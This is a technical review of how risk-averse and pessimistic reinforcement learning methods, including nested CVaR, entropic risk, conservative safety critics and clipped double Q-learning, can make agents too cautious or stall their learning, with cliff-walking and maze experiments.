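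The grid also limits how much return an agent can lose by being too cautious. The route along the top row is only four moves longer than the shortest one. Falling sends the agent back to the start, so it can't end the walk early that way, and without discounting it can't gain by waiting. Klima and colleagues say that the cliff has too few safe, short paths to separate the methods well.

The results were clearer in a second grid, where two agents jointly steer one robot around puddles. At ϰ = 0.01, Q(κ) found a path of six moves, as short as Q-learning's but farther from the puddles. At ϰ = 0.1, its path took eight moves. A little pessimism can thus lead a learner to choose the safer of two equally short paths.

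### A cliff with a time limit

In *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan and colleagues, 2025), the agent has 15 steps on a grid and can choose not to cross. Reaching the goal at step h returns 1 − h/30, a fall returns −0.5, and doing neither returns 0.

Marthe and colleagues calculated the best policy under entropic risk for every β from −10 to 10. At β = 10 the agent takes the risky path by the cliff, and at β = −5 it takes the safe one. At β = −10 it keeps away from the cliff and doesn't try to reach the goal.

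To see how strong this aversion is, suppose the agent is somewhere safe and could reach the goal at step 12, for a return of 0.6. A risk-neutral agent would go unless the chance of falling on the way was above about 55%. The highest chance the agent accepts drops to about 7.8% at β = −5 and 0.67% at β = −10. At the 0.67% limit, an agent that stays put gives up about 148 successful crossings for each fall it prevents, as though the penalty for a fall were about 89 points instead of half a point.

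The agent's forecast is correct in all of these cases, so anyone who disagrees with its choice at β = −10 disagrees with its objective.

Marthe and colleagues also scored several policies on this grid. The lowest fall rate that any policy could achieve was 3.72%, compared with 4.50% for the risk-neutral policy. The policy most likely to reach the goal failed 4.65% of the time, and the risk-neutral one 4.84%. There was therefore little for caution to gain. (The paper gives the slip probability as 0.3 when it describes the policies and 0.1 when it describes the scores. The scores fit 0.1 better, since a first move beside the cliff would otherwise cause more falls than 3.72% by itself.)

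The nested policies did far worse. Nested VaR and nested CVaR both scored −0.5 at every α tested, from 0.05 to 0.5. Marthe and colleagues label these scores as measures of the return each policy earned, not the agent's predictions, and each score belongs to a separate policy. At α = 0.05, a score of −0.5 means only that at least about 5% of runs ended in a fall, which is close to the risk-neutral rate. At α = 0.5, it means that at least half did.

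The compounding of nested pessimism cannot explain this result, although it looks like the cause. VaR at α = 0.5 is the median, and each move goes as intended at least 70% of the time, so the median outcome of a move is the intended one. An agent using nested VaR at 0.5 should therefore plan as if the ground were not slippery and go straight for the goal. Half of the runs under the better policies reached the goal by about step 7, so the walk is short, and with a slip probability of 0.1 the agent should fall off the cliff in well under half of its runs.

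Nested CVaR at α = 0.5 is more cautious, but its imaginary opponent can at most double the chance of each slip, which is not enough to make falling look like the best option when the agent could retreat from the cliff and collect 0. Marthe and colleagues do not explain why these policies fell so often. A coding error or an arbitrary choice between tied actions might be responsible. I would treat the two scores at α = 0.5 as weak evidence against nested measures until someone repeats the experiment.

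A nested version of a third objective, the probability of a return at or below a threshold, produced a policy that fell every time. In this case, the objective itself may be the problem. If its recursion follows the usual nested form, it adds rewards to probabilities and compares the sum with a threshold meant for returns, so the result may have little to do with the chance of falling.

The same researchers got less dramatic results on a task where a shop manages its stock over ten periods. A policy trained on nested CVaR at α = 0.05 scored 30.00 on static CVaR at that level, slightly below the risk-neutral policy's 31.45. At α = 0.5 the nested policy was slightly better, with 44.89 against 44.74. Nesting did not severely harm performance on this task, but at α = 0.05 it failed to improve the worst outcomes, which it was meant to protect.

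### Grids on which caution worked

In *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs*, Wang, Gadot and colleagues (2024) used a slippery cliff to test an agent that prepares for the worst of several possible transition models. If the agent falls, it receives a penalty and returns to the start. Under the nominal model, which has a small slip probability, the best policy walks beside the cliff. Under the worst model in the permitted range, the best policy tends to keep away from the edge.

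Their method learns the cautious policy from the nominal model alone. At each step, a simulator draws several possible next states, and the method picks one of them with probability proportional to

exp(−(v(s′) − average v) / κ)

Here v is the learned value of a state, and κ, unrelated to the κ in Q(κ), controls the strength of the pessimism. Low-value states come up more often than they should, so an ordinary learner trained on the result becomes cautious. The imaginary opponent under entropic risk reweights outcomes in the same exponential way.

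Suppose a move has a 2.5% chance of ending in a fall worth −113 and otherwise leads to a cell worth −6. If the simulator draws many candidates, κ = 50 raises the chance of the fall to about 18%, and κ = 10 raises it above 99%. Drawing fewer candidates limits the distortion. With five, the chance of the fall is at most 12%, because only about 12% of batches contain one.

Wang and colleagues found that the learned policy closely resembled the correct worst-model policy. Their map of actions and values is enough to check that the algorithm works, but it doesn't show how many falls were prevented or how much reward the agent gave up to prevent them. In a larger task, where a simulated figure has to run, the cautious agent earned less reward than the ordinary one under the nominal model and more when they disturbed the figure's movements.

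Luo and Delage (2026), in *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR*, designed a cliff-walking task in which an agent's route should show whether it is risk-averse. Each safe move earns −1, and a fall earns −100 and ends the episode. Beside the cliff, an agent that moves left or right has a 20% chance of sliding over the edge. In part of the row above, the same moves carry a 10% chance of sliding one row toward the cliff. According to the paper, a risk-neutral agent should take this middle row and a risk-averse one a longer route.

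They tested two nested measures, CVaR at α = 0.1 and an expectile at α = 0.05. An expectile is the value at which the weighted gains and shortfalls around it balance. At α = 0.05, a shortfall counts 19 times as much as a gain, which corresponds to Mihatsch and Neuneier's reweighting rule with κ = 0.9. The experimenters' own algorithms for both measures learned the longer route. An earlier expectile algorithm also learned it, but more slowly.

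These results show that the algorithms can learn a risk-averse policy, but this grid cannot reveal excessive risk aversion. The longer route avoids all the slippery cells, so its return is certain. An agent with any smaller α would also choose it, and so would even Heger's worst-case agent.

It also isn't clear that the detour prevents any falls. Only sideways moves can slide, so unless a wall is in the way, a careful agent that slides out of the middle row can climb straight back up, wasting a few steps but never going over the edge.

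Researchers have also reported benefits from caution on other small problems. In *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures*, Coache and Jaimungal (2022) applied nested risk measures to a robot avoiding obstacles and to two financial tasks. In one financial task, the agent trades an asset whose price tends to return to its mean. With nested CVaR at α = 0.2, the agent waited for larger price deviations before trading, and its results varied less and included fewer large losses. Plots of the distribution of final wealth over 30,000 episodes, for several settings, show both the gains that caution gave up and the losses it avoided.

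There is less evidence for risk-averse SARSA. García and Fernández mention a version by Morimura and colleagues that estimates the distribution of returns and acts on CVaR, but they say it had proved effective only in a very simple task with 14 states.

The following table compares the cliff experiments.

| Study | Grid | Slips or attacks | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaskett, as reported by García and Fernández | Stochastic cliff world, layout not given | Rate not given | Worst case; β-pessimistic with β = 0.5 | Worst-case agent did not reach the goal; the other sometimes did |
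| Klima and colleagues | Textbook cliff; fall −100, then restart | None, 10% random moves, or attacks at 0.1–20% | Q(κ), with ϰ = 0.1 or equal to the attack rate | After training, at least as good as Expected Sarsa |
| Marthe and colleagues | 15 steps; fall −0.5, goal 1 − h/30 | 10% for scores, 30% for policies | Entropic, β from −10 to 10 | No attempt to reach the goal at β = −10; lowest possible fall rate 3.72%, risk-neutral 4.50% |
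| Marthe and colleagues | Same | 10% | Nested VaR and CVaR, α from 0.05 to 0.5 | Score of −0.5 at every α |
| Wang and colleagues | Fall brings a penalty, then restart | Small, varied within a range | Worst model in a set | Agent tends to keep off the edge; no fall rates |
| Luo and Delage | −1 per move; fall −100, ends episode | 20% beside the cliff, 10% in part of the next row | Nested expectile, α = 0.05; nested CVaR, α = 0.1 | Agents learned the longer route |

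### A test that could reveal over-pessimism

If an experimenter records only how often an agent takes the detour, more caution never looks worse unless the agent refuses to move. That agent would score low, but so would a reckless one. A better test needs a different grid and a fuller record of what happens on it.

In a cliff-walking test for over-pessimism, every route to the goal should carry some risk, because even the most risk-averse agent possible will pass if there is a safe route. The agent should also have a way to avoid the walk, such as a fall that ends the episode, an exit, or a safe cell where it can wait. In at least some versions, the risk should be low enough that any sensible designer would want the agent to attempt the walk. Gagne and Dayan's lava grid had these features and a range of α values, and it showed a nested agent quitting at the start.

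The experimenter should then vary the aversion parameter from neutral to extreme, switch off exploration for the evaluation, and count the goals reached, accidental falls, chosen falls and time-outs at each setting. To distinguish the two kinds of fall, the program has to log both the action the agent selected and the move that followed. If the agent selected a safe direction and slipped, the fall was accidental. For time-outs, the log should also show whether the agent ever left the start, since staying there and getting lost are different problems.

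The table gives an example of such a record, with exact results for β-pessimistic Q-learning without discounting in the seven-move corridor, where each move has a 1% chance of slipping. As before, the reward is −1 for a step and −100 for any fall, accidental or chosen, and a fall ends the episode. There are no time-outs because the agent has nowhere to wait.

| β | Predicted value of walking | Goals | Accidental falls | Chosen falls | Average return |
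|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −13.5 | 93.2% | 6.8% | 0% | −13.5 |
| 0.1 | −55.5 | 93.2% | 6.8% | 0% | −13.5 |
| 0.3 | −92.0 | 93.2% | 6.8% | 0% | −13.5 |
| 0.5 | −100.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | −100 |

The agent always walks until β reaches about 0.47, when it switches to always stepping off. Counting goals at β = 0.1 and β = 0.3 would therefore reveal no harm from this kind of pessimism, but the agent's predictions are already too low. It expects to do 42 points worse than it does at β = 0.1, and 78.5 points worse at β = 0.3.

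At β = 0.5 the warning disappears because the agent correctly predicts the return of the action it takes. It predicts −100 for stepping off, steps off, and receives −100. It never walks, so it collects no evidence about walking. The experimenter therefore has to force it to walk in some episodes. Those episodes would average −13.5, whereas the agent predicts −100.5.

With a risk-averse objective, the predicted value and the observed result must use the same risk measure. For static CVaR, the experimenter can average the returns from the worst episodes. For a nested measure, the experimenter would have to calculate the correct value from the true slip probabilities. Giving the agent the correct values for its objective also helps to find the cause of a bad choice. If the agent still does not walk, the objective is too averse; otherwise, its estimates were at fault.

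The test needs many episodes when falls are rare. Reliably distinguishing Marthe and colleagues' fall rates of 3.72% and 4.50% would take roughly 10,000 episodes per policy. Luo and Delage evaluated ten episodes at a time, which is enough to see which route an agent prefers but not to measure a risk of a few percent. On a small grid with known probabilities, it is easier to calculate the outcome rates exactly, as in the table above.

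Testing many values of the risk parameter β need not take much computation. For entropic risk, Marthe and colleagues use the gap between the best and second-best actions to calculate how far β can move before the policy could change. Their algorithm skips ahead by that amount and takes small steps only near a change. In their cliff-walking experiment, it needed up to 100 times fewer evaluations than a search over evenly spaced values. Designers can then compare the resulting policies on outcomes they understand, such as the fall rate, and pick one without choosing β in advance.

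If a higher pessimism setting in such a test leads to fewer goals and just as many falls, including those the agent chose, the extra pessimism has achieved nothing. If it leads to fewer goals and fewer falls, the designers have to decide how many successful crossings they would give up to prevent one fall. Marthe and colleagues' agent gave up 148 at β = −10, which few people would accept if the penalty for a fall were only half a point.

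### What a small grid cannot show

An agent on a grid can visit every cell thousands of times. Klima and colleagues trained theirs for 100,000 episodes on a few dozen cells. This much training largely removes errors due to scarce data, leaving mostly the pessimism that the designers put into the objective or the learning rule. By contrast, a robot or a trading program may meet most situations only once and has to estimate their values from similar ones. A single bad experience can then lower its estimates for many situations it has never seen, which cannot happen when a table stores a separate value for each cell.

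In a grid, the experimenter also knows where the cliff is, how likely a slip is and how large the penalty for a fall is, and can therefore say exactly when caution becomes excessive. In most real tasks, the designers are unsure of all three. A grid test can show that a learning rule fails even in these favourable conditions, but an agent that passes may still be over-pessimistic in other tasks.

A parameter that works on a grid may not work on a larger task. Luo and Delage used CVaR at α = 0.1 in their cliff-walking task. For a simulated moon lander and a balancing pendulum, both controlled by neural networks, they tried 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and chose 0.9, which is close to risk-neutral. Performance suffered when α was too small. They suggest that an agent still uncertain about its environment may become too cautious to explore it, and so learn more slowly.

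## Experiments in which risk aversion blocks learning

For a small grid, a program can calculate the best risk-averse policy exactly. On larger tasks, a neural network has to learn the policy from trial episodes, and learning can fail even when the objective ranks policies as the designers would. In several experiments, the agent failed to find a good cautious policy that existed because its training made little use of the episodes that would have helped it learn that policy.

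### Learning only from the worst episodes

Policy-gradient methods play a batch of episodes and then adjust the network's parameters to make some of the actions in them more likely and others less likely. The usual version for CVaR keeps only the worst fraction α of the batch. For each of those episodes, it changes the parameters in proportion to

(R − q) Σ ∇ log π(a | s)

Here R is the episode's return and q is the highest return among the worst episodes. The sum over the episode's steps gives the direction that would make its actions more likely. Since R − q is never positive, the update can only make those actions less likely.

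Suppose an agent is in a maze where each of the first 32 steps earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 16. A long route of 20 steps returns −4, and a short route of 8 steps returns 8 unless the agent meets a guard, who imposes a heavy penalty. Wandering without reaching the goal returns −32. With a batch of 100 episodes and α = 0.05, the update uses only the five worst episodes. In this batch, 45 episodes wander, 30 take the long route and 25 take the short one. Five of those 25 meet the guard and return −40, −45, −52, −60 and −75. These are the five worst returns, so q = −40 and the weights are 0, −5, −12, −20 and −35. The update reasonably makes the short route less likely, but the 30 successes on the long route do not affect the update.

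After more such updates, the agent may stop taking the short route altogether, wandering in 70 episodes and taking the long route in 30. The worst five episodes now all return −32, so q is also −32, every weight is zero, and the policy stops changing. Always taking the long route would raise CVaR from −32 to −4, and the agent already takes that route in 30% of episodes. The objective is sound, but the worst five episodes contain no information about how to raise CVaR.

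The gradient is zero whenever at least five episodes in the batch fail to reach the goal. Even if the agent reached the goal 90% of the time, only about 2.4% of batches would have fewer than five failures, so this method can improve the agent only once it already reaches the goal almost every time.

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Chow and colleagues, 2022) calls the neglect of good episodes "blindness to success". It also proves that a flat tail, where a policy's worst returns are all equal, is hard to escape. If the worst 25% of returns are equal, α is 0.05 and each batch has 400 episodes, the probability of escaping within a million updates is below one in ten million. A larger batch makes escape even less likely, because the share of equal returns in the batch stays closer to 25%.

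Their GuardedMaze task has the same structure as the example. During training, the CVaR agent took the long path in up to half of its episodes, but never in the worst 5%. It learned that staying away from the goal was better than risking the guard, and once its worst returns were all −32, it had no gradient left. Neither larger batches nor a warm start from an already trained policy helped.

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, found the same failure in a modified maze with α = 0.1 and 50 episodes per batch. In the run whose gradients they plotted, the gradient was zero most of the time. The same method succeeded at balancing a pendulum, where the agent earns a reward of 1 for every step it keeps the pendulum up. Failed episodes early in training probably differ in length on this task, and therefore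 in return.

The method also failed on two simulated walking robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, which stayed close to where they started. This is weaker evidence against risk aversion, because a risk-neutral policy gradient might have failed as well. Plain policy gradients do poorly on such robots, so Luo and colleagues used a more advanced algorithm for their risk-neutral comparison. Each batch also had only 15 episodes. With α = 0.2, the method used only three of them, and one of those three always had a weight of zero.

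### A constrained agent that takes neither path

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu et al., 2025) adapts GuardedMaze for agents that maximise reward subject to a limit on cost. The short path costs 2, or 20 if the guard is present, and the long path always costs 4. The average cost of the worst 5% of episodes must not exceed 5. With a guard probability of 15%, the short path costs 4.7 on average, so a risk-neutral agent may take it. But the worst 5% of episodes on the short path all cost 20, so a risk-averse agent should take the long path.

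The risk-averse agent, a published method called WCSAC, often took neither path. It learned the long path in six of ten training runs when the guard probability was 15% and in three of ten when it was 10%. These runs already included a small bonus along the long path, added because agents in earlier tests got stuck in a corner.

McCarthy and colleagues say the agent failed because it overestimated the cost of the long path and therefore did not explore it. This is plausible, but they did not measure the agent's estimates. The long path also has a cost of 4 in both settings, so overestimation alone does not explain why the agent did worse when the guard was rarer.

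The proposed remedy, ORAC, trains the same kind of cautious policy but collects data with a second, more optimistic one. Several networks predict each action's reward and cost. Where their predictions differ, the exploring policy assumes a reward above the average and a cost below it. Suppose two networks predict costs of 4 and 8 for the long path. The average of 6 is over the limit, but in the maze experiments ORAC subtracted two standard deviations, here 4, which leaves 2, so the agent tries the path. Once it has found that the path really costs 4, the networks' predictions should converge and the optimism should disappear.

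ORAC learned the long path in all ten runs at 15% and in eight of ten at 10%. Its total of 18 out of 20 compares with 9 out of 20 for WCSAC, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. The paper also reports that ORAC learned faster, but its averages count every failed run as 500,000 steps. At 15%, those averages imply that WCSAC's six successful runs took about 180,000 steps, while ORAC's ten took 230,000, so ORAC was more reliable there but not faster.

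The gains were smaller in larger tasks. In a simulation of a building's energy use, WCSAC scored −1,418 and ORAC −1,299, and both stayed within the cost limit. The risk-neutral agent scored −606, but its average cost exceeded the limit, so meeting the constraint accounts for some of the other two agents' lower reward. In two robot navigation tasks, the differences in reward were mostly within the variation between runs.

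### Safety critics that exaggerate cost

Many constrained agents use a safety critic, a network that predicts the total future cost of an action. A conservative safety critic deliberately predicts a higher cost than the data suggest, to guard against underestimating a danger. This pessimism in the estimate can leave the agent with no signal about how to change its actions, much as a flat tail does. For example, if three neighbouring steering angles have true costs of 2, 6 and 10 but the critic predicts 12 for all of them, the agent has no reason to steer toward the safest one.

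Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, measured this effect in CarGoal2, where a simulated car must reach goals among hazards. They compared the slopes of each critic's predicted cost map with those of the true map. The mean squared error was 0.58 for an ordinary critic, 1.95 for a conservative one, and 0.10 for their own, which is pessimistic mainly about actions with high predicted cost and high uncertainty.

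The table gives average reward and cost per episode for agents trained with the three critics.

| Task | Ordinary critic: reward / cost | Conservative critic: reward / cost | Uncertainty-aware critic: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
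| CarButton2 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| FetchReach | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

These results are better evidence for the new, uncertainty-aware critic than for the criticism of the conservative one. The uncertainty-aware critic had a lower cost than the conservative critic in five of six tasks and a clearly higher reward in four. But the conservative critic had a higher reward than the ordinary critic in four tasks. In CarGoal2 it did better than the ordinary critic on both reward and cost, even though the error in its slopes was more than three times as large. It was clearly worse on both only in FetchReach, a robot-arm task where its reward varied widely (−1.53 ± 6.51). The paper's headline cost reduction of nearly 40% is for CarButton1, relative to an agent with no safety critic.

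### A planner that avoids finding out

Risk aversion can also reduce the information an agent gathers within an episode. *Depth or Description?* (Sengupta, 2026) studies a planner that can give up some return to consult sensors before it acts. The planner values each option as (1 − μ) times the average return plus μ times CVaR. With a nested backup, it applies the same formula again to the values it expects after each possible sensor reading. A useful sensor makes those values vary, since good news raises them and bad news lowers them. The nested planner treats this variation as a risk, which an uninformative sensor would not create.

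In Sengupta's worked example, conditions are safe with probability 0.9. Acting earns 1 if they are safe and −1 if they are not, and waiting earns 0. The planner can first use a probe, which reduces the reward by 0.02 and reads "calm" 90% of the time in safe conditions and 50% of the time in risky ones. With μ = 0.5 and CVaR taken over the worst fifth of outcomes, acting at once is worth 0.4. Acting after a calm reading is worth 0.651, and after an alarm the planner waits, which is worth 0. A planner that averages these two values, using the 86% probability of a calm reading, rates the probe at 0.54 and uses it. The nested planner rates the probe at 0.358 and acts at once, which raises the chance of a loss from 5% to 10%.

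That choice is not clearly a mistake. Acting at once has a higher average return, 0.80 compared with 0.74 with the probe. The worst fifth of outcomes averages 0 without the probe and −0.22 with it, because an alarm often makes the planner give up a safe reward. The probe helps only on a stricter measure, the average of the worst tenth of outcomes, which is −1 without it and −0.52 with it.

The larger test is better evidence of harm. Sengupta generated 300 random decision problems, each with a bad state that had a 4% to 15% probability, a bold action that loses 2, 4 or 8 in that state, a hedge, an option to wait, and two or three sensors, one of which could detect the danger. Every probability was known, so the program could calculate each policy's results exactly. Sengupta compared nested planning with averaged planning at the same μ, not with a risk-neutral agent.

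With μ = 0.25, nesting lowered the average of the worst tenth of outcomes by about 0.10 and raised by a third the chance of losing at least half of the maximum. The mildly risk-averse planner consulted the sensors less often and then took the bold action unprotected. With μ = 0.5 and CVaR over the worst 5%, nesting helped slightly. With two-step lookahead, this CVaR improved by 0.040 (interval 0.014 to 0.067) and the average return fell by 0.037. With μ = 1 and the same CVaR level, the planner always waited.

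Sengupta fixed the protocol before seeing any results, which makes a chance finding less likely, but reports no uncertainty interval for the harm at μ = 0.25. The effects are averages over invented problems, so the one-third increase in large losses may not carry over to a real task. The direction of the effect still matters, because a designer might assume that a small amount of risk aversion can only make an agent safer.

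### When pessimistic weighting helped

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*. Their method also gives bad episodes more weight, but it never discards the good ones. It ranks the 30 episodes in a batch by return and weights them according to a curve that Wang proposed for pricing insurance risks:

w(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + η)

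Here p is the fraction of episodes at or below a given return, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and an episode's weight is proportional to the slope of w. A weight of 1 is neutral. At η = 0.5, an episode at the 5th percentile has a weight of about 2.0, and one at the 95th has a weight of about 0.39. Under CVaR at α = 0.05, the worst 5% of episodes each have a weight of 20 and the rest have none.

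Markowitz and colleagues tested this in six tasks from Safety Gym, in which simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among obstacles. The agents earned more total reward and incurred lower penalties than two standard methods, PPO and TRPO, in five tasks with η = 0.5 and in the sixth with η = 0.25. The update rule also differs from PPO's in other ways, so the fairest comparison is with the same method trained on the plain average. The scores below are average rewards after training, including penalties, from 1,000 test episodes for each of five training runs.

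| Task | Optimistic, η = −0.5 | Plain average | Pessimistic, η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal2 | 11.0 | 15.6 | 17.9 |
| CarButton2 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 16.7 |
| PointPush2 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 9.3 |

The pessimistic agents scored higher on average than the risk-neutral agents, even though the risk-neutral agents were trained to maximise that average. The risk-neutral agents therefore had not found their best policy, and pessimism had improved the learning itself.

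Markowitz and colleagues explain this partly by exploration. In ordinary training, an agent's actions become less random as it finds things that work. Extra weight on bad episodes slows this process, so the agent keeps trying alternatives for longer. But another method they tested kept its actions even more random and got less reward, so they also credit the continual attention to situations the agent handles badly. When they raised η far enough in one task, reward fell, which they attribute to the agent ignoring good outcomes too much.

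Pessimism stopped exploration in the maze but prolonged it in Safety Gym. One likely reason is how much weight the successes receive. In the stuck batch, with 70 episodes at −32 and 30 at −4, the successes would have 30% of the weight under the plain average, 15% under Wang's curve at η = 0.5, and none under CVaR at α = 0.05. With 15%, the agent could still learn to take the long route.

The rewards probably matter as well. Safety Gym robots earn partial reward for progress, so even bad episodes differ in return and show which actions were less bad. In GuardedMaze, every wandering episode returns −32, and only the successful episodes contain the better route. None of these researchers tried both weightings on both kinds of task, so the relative importance of the two factors is unknown.

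### Comparing the remedies

A moderate weighting such as Wang's avoids the flat tail, but it changes the agent's objective. Suppose the guard is present in 6% of episodes and lowers the short route's return from 8 to −60. Under Wang's weighting at η = 0.5, the short route is valued at −1.9, so the agent still chooses it over the long route, valued at −4. Under CVaR at α = 0.05, the short route is valued at −60. Designers who care about the worst 5% of outcomes therefore need another way to learn the CVaR-optimal policy.

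One option is to increase the aversion gradually. Greenberg and colleagues began training with α = 1, so that every episode counted, and then gradually lowered it to the target. In GuardedMaze the agent still learned the short path, possibly because it is the best route on average and the agent had already settled on it early in training. They then added a sampler that makes difficult conditions, such as a large penalty from the guard, more frequent in training. CVaR selects episodes that went badly through either bad luck or a bad strategy. The sampler selects only for bad luck, so the agent can still learn from whatever succeeds under hard conditions. The combined method learned the long path. Luo and colleagues point out, however, that it works only if the experimenter knows and can control the relevant conditions, which is realistic in a simulator but rarely outside one.

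Luo and colleagues mix in a risk-neutral policy instead:

π(a | s) = w(s) π′(a | s) + (1 − w(s)) πₙ(a | s)

The risk-neutral part, πₙ, can learn from every episode. CVaR training adjusts only π′ and the weight w(s), which determines how often π′ chooses the action in state s. In the maze, the two routes need different actions only near the start, and w(s) was high only there. The mixture learned the long path, which plain CVaR training failed to learn, but the researchers had given it the optimal risk-neutral policy in advance. In a moon-landing task, it learned πₙ during training, earned about as much reward as a risk-neutral agent, and landed more often on the side without random rewards. The approach suits tasks that need caution in only some states. πₙ would help little if the cautious policy differed from the risk-neutral one in almost every state.

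Separating exploration from the final objective, as ORAC does, requires neither control over the conditions nor a task of that kind. But it depends on disagreement between networks to identify where the agent lacks knowledge. If all the networks overestimate the long path's cost by the same amount, the exploring policy has no incentive to take that path. ORAC also doesn't guarantee safety during training, because by design it sends the agent to places where the cost might be high. This is usually acceptable in a simulator, where ORAC or the sampler would be a sensible first choice. With a physical robot, the designers would have to limit where it may explore.

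Before choosing any of these remedies, designers should check that training is the problem. They can script a cautious policy, such as always taking the long path, and score it on the agent's objective. If it scores higher than the learned policy, training is at fault, and making the objective less risk-averse would only hide the problem. Designers can then count the batches with zero gradient to see whether a flat tail is the cause.

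## Underestimated values in deep reinforcement learning

An agent trained only to maximize its average return can still be too pessimistic, because many widely used algorithms deliberately lower their value estimates. Their designers added this pessimism to counteract ordinary Q-learning's tendency to overestimate values.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Q-learning's target uses the highest estimated value among the next actions. If the estimates contain errors, the highest one probably has a positive error. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the agent's estimate of each is off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher estimate is +1 unless both errors are negative, which happens a quarter of the time, so on average it is

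0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5

Each estimate is right on average, but the target is half a point too high. The bias usually grows with the number of actions. Thrun and Schwartz showed in 1993 that if errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the target can be too high by up to γ(m − 1)/(m + 1), where m is the number of actions. With γ close to 1, this limit is about 0.33 for two actions and 0.82 for ten.

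In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) tested whether DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning that plays Atari games, overestimates values in practice. They compared its average value estimate with the discounted rewards it went on to collect. The estimates were consistently too high in the six games they plotted. In two, the overestimation was extreme, and the scores dropped when it began.

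Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt proposed in 2010, keeps two sets of estimates. It uses one to choose the next action and the other to estimate that action's value. In the example above, the second set's error is independent of the choice, so the target averages 0, the correct value. But if one action is worth 0 and the other −1, the first set ranks the worse action higher a quarter of the time, so the target averages −0.25 instead of 0.

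### Taking the lower of two estimates

Actor-critic methods use one network, the actor, to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate their values. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, found that double Q-learning still left some overestimation there, partly because two critics that learn from the same stored experience make similar errors. Their remedy, clipped double Q-learning, uses the lower of the two estimates:

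target = R + γ min( Q₁(S′, A′), Q₂(S′, A′) )

A′ is the action the actor chooses in the next state. Two of the most widely used algorithms for simulated robots, TD3 and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), use this target.

The table shows the average error of each target for the two-action example, leaving out rewards and discounting. The entry for clipped double Q-learning assumes that the first network picks the action and that the two networks' errors are independent.

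| Method | Both actions worth 0 | One worth 0, the other −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| Double Q-learning | 0 | −0.25 |
| Clipped double Q-learning | −0.25 | −0.5 |

If the two critics had identical errors, taking the minimum of their estimates would not reduce the overestimation. So the direction of the bias in a real agent depends on how similar its critics are.

A small error in the target can become a large error in the values, because each estimate feeds into the estimate for the state before it. Suppose each update underestimates the next state's value by a further 0.25. The last state before the end of a chain accumulates one such error, the state before that accumulates two, and so on. In a task that never ends, with γ = 0.99, the total error approaches 0.99 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 25. If an agent earns 1 per step, the true value is 100, but the agent would predict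 about 75.

Underestimating every action's value by the same amount would do no harm, because the actions would keep their ranking. But taking the minimum of two critics' estimates lowers a value more when the critics disagree more. If each critic's error for an action is independently +σ or −σ with equal probability, the minimum is σ/2 too low on average. The underestimate is then 0.1 for a familiar action with σ = 0.2 and 2 for an unfamiliar one with σ = 4. The unfamiliar action could therefore be 1 point better and still look 0.9 worse on average.

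Fujimoto and colleagues regard this preference for familiar states as a benefit because it makes policy updates safer. They also consider underestimation far preferable to overestimation, since the actor avoids actions with low estimates and so does not spread the error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, still gives the usual view that underestimation mainly slows improvement, while overestimation pulls the actor toward actions that only look good. However, an agent that avoids an action also collects no evidence that could correct its estimate.

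### Too little exploration

Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019) named this problem pessimistic underexploration in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*. SAC draws its actions from a bell-shaped distribution around a preferred action. If the lower estimate has a false peak, the actor moves toward it and the distribution narrows, so the agent rarely tries the more distant actions that would show that the peak is false.

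Their algorithm, Optimistic Actor-Critic, learns a cautious policy but explores with a more optimistic one, as ORAC does. For example, the critics might rate a familiar action at 50 and 52 and a new one at 40 and 70. The familiar action is better by the lower estimates, 50 to 40, but the new one is better by an upper estimate such as the higher of each pair, 70 to 52. The algorithm keeps training stable by limiting how far the exploring policy can move from the learned one.

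On Humanoid, a simulated walking figure, Optimistic Actor-Critic scored 5,033 ± 147 and SAC scored 4,586 ± 117 (90% confidence intervals), a gain of about 10%. Optimistic Actor-Critic did somewhat better than SAC on Ant and the same on Walker, and the results on HalfCheetah varied too much to tell which was better.

Some of the gain on Humanoid may come from how the exploring policy samples actions rather than from removing pessimism, because the policy also shifts in one direction instead of sampling equally on both sides of the preferred action. Ciosek and colleagues tested a version that kept this shift but followed the lower estimate. Following the upper estimate worked better on Humanoid and made little or no difference on the other tasks. So pessimism reduced exploration on Humanoid, the hardest task, but there is less evidence that it did so elsewhere.

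### Getting stuck at a low value

Underestimation can also stop an agent from improving even when it tries the better action. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu et al., 2021) gives an example in which an agent in state s₀ can stay there for a reward of 1.1 per step or move permanently to s₁, which pays 1 per step. With γ = 0.99, staying forever is worth 110 and moving is worth 100. Every update adds a random error between −1 and 1 to each estimate, to imitate the imperfect training of a neural network.

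Suppose double Q-learning currently values s₀ at 100.16. Staying for one more step is then worth

1.1 + 0.99 × 100.16 = 100.26

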